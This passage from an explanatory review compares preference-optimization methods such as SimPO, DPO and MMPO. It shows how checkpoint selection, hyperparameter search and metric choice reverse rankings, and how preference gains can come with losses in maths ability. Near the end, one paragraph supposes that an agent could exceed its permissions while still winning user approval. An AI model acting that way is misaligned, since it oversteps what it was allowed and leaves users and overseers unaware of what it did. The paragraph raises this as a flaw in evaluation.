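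The search ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, counting learning rates. If the researchers tried them all, SimPO had more chances of a lucky result. This can't fully explain its lead, since another method, SLiC-HF, had 64 combinations and did much worse.

Every method in this study beat the SFT model on Arena-Hard in all four settings. Qu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

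### Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers have to choose which one to report. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, October 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with a new method, MMPO, which raises the combined probability of both answers in a pair while giving more weight to the preferred one. They trained models with each method for five epochs (passes through the data) at three values of β, which controls the influence of the reference model.

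The researchers measured the length-controlled win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, averaged over two LLM judges. They also measured average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, to see whether the model had kept its general abilities. They reported results for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and for the one with the highest win rate.

| Model size | Method | Win rate at the most accurate checkpoint | Highest win rate | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the checkpoint with the highest win rate |
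|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | MMPO | 61.9% | 68.1% | 34.4% | 34.1% |
| 135 million | DPO | 6.2% | 16.3% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| 360 million | MMPO | 66.5% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| 360 million | DPO | 57.1% | 71.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| 1 billion | MMPO | 64.0% | 67.3% | 46.7% | 43.9% |
| 1 billion | DPO | 46.6% | 51.5% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| 8 billion | MMPO | 57.1% | 63.4% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
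| 8 billion | DPO | 64.0% | 64.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% |

For the 360-million-parameter model, which method has the higher win rate depends on the choice of checkpoint. MMPO leads by 9.4 points at the most accurate checkpoints, and DPO leads by 4.3 points at the checkpoints with the highest win rates. For the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO loses to the SFT model at one checkpoint and beats it at the other. With 805 instructions, both the 4.3-point lead and DPO's change from a loss to a win could be chance. The 9.4-point lead is less likely to be sampling error, though retraining with another seed might change it.

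The highest win rates are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of up to 15 results and was selected on the same instructions used to calculate it.

Accuracy on stored pairs would have led to different choices again. Najafi and Fyshe found that this accuracy was highest at the smallest β for every model. At that β, the win rate of DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training, while with a larger β it reached 51.4%. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's margin, accuracy on stored pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell.

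Najafi and Fyshe also tested SimPO and reported that DPO beat it in all their experiments, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found. This contradicts their own figures for the smallest model, where SimPO had a win rate of about 37% and DPO had 16.3%. Their results may differ from Meng and colleagues' because they used mostly smaller models, trained only a small set of added weights in the largest one, and measured win rates against the SFT model instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Their printed formula for SimPO also omits the division by length. If their code omitted it too, SimPO would be expected to perform poorly, because Meng and colleagues had found that removing it did the most damage.

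### Preference gains and other abilities

A model can gain on every preference benchmark and still get worse at something else. Meng and colleagues also ran their models on standard tests with fixed answers, including MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). SimPO changed the Llama 3 instruct model's scores as follows:

| Test | SFT model | After SimPO | Change |
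|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0% | 44.7% | +18.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3% | 33.8% | +11.5 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 8.1 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 60.7 | +9.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | 68.7 | 50.7 | −18.0 |

DPO also lowered the same model's maths score, to 49.8, so the loss is not specific to SimPO. One possible reason is that these methods only widen the gap between two answers, so the correct answer can become less likely as long as the wrong one falls further. In maths, the two may differ by a single digit. Meng and colleagues also mention that the test prompts may have been formatted differently from the training data, in which case the model may have lost less ability than the score suggests.

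The method that does best on a preference benchmark can be mediocre on standard tests, and vice versa. On the Mistral base model, SimPO had the highest raw win rate of the nine methods on AlpacaEval 2 (20.8%), but averaged 59.3 on six standard tests. KTO had the highest average on those tests (63.4), but ranked seventh in win rate (9.1%). KTO raised the GSM8K score from 28.1 to 38.5, while SimPO lowered it to 22.2.

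*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compared LLM judges' preferences with separate measures of factual knowledge, instruction following and safety, and found no correlation between them. This fits the RLHF runs in which people approved of more answers but the number of correct answers did not rise. Gains on one preference test also may not carry over to another. Lambert has observed that gains on AlpacaEval did not bring proportionate gains on Arena.

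The problem is greater for agents, which combine a model with software and tools to carry out tasks instead of only writing answers. A user may like the result without knowing what the agent did to get it, so an agent that exceeds its permissions could still win the user's approval. Arena has added a separate leaderboard for agents and, later, an Agent Arena Index.

The table below lists the main cases from this section. The gains are in different units, so averaging across rows would be meaningless.

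| Study | Models | Result under one metric | Result under another | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT | GPT-4 as judge: over 60% | People: 36% wins, 31.5% ties | Size |
| Lee and colleagues | RLAIF against the SFT model, summaries | Human win rate: 71% | Corrected for length: 59% | Size |
| Lee and colleagues | RLHF and RLAIF, harmless dialogue | Reward-model accuracy: 72.1% and 69.7% | Harmless answers: 76% and 88% | Order |
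| Meng and colleagues | R-DPO and CPO, Mistral instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: 27.3% and 23.8% | Arena-Hard: 16.1% and 22.6% | Order |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO against the SFT model, Llama 3 instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: +18.7 points | GSM8K: −18.0 points | Sign |
| Najafi and Fyshe | MMPO and DPO, 360 million parameters | Win rates at the most accurate checkpoints: 66.5% and 57.1% | Highest win rates: 67.5% and 71.8% | Order |
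| Najafi and Fyshe | DPO against the SFT model, 1 billion parameters | Win rate at the most accurate checkpoint: 46.6% | Highest win rate: 51.5% | Sign, possibly by chance |
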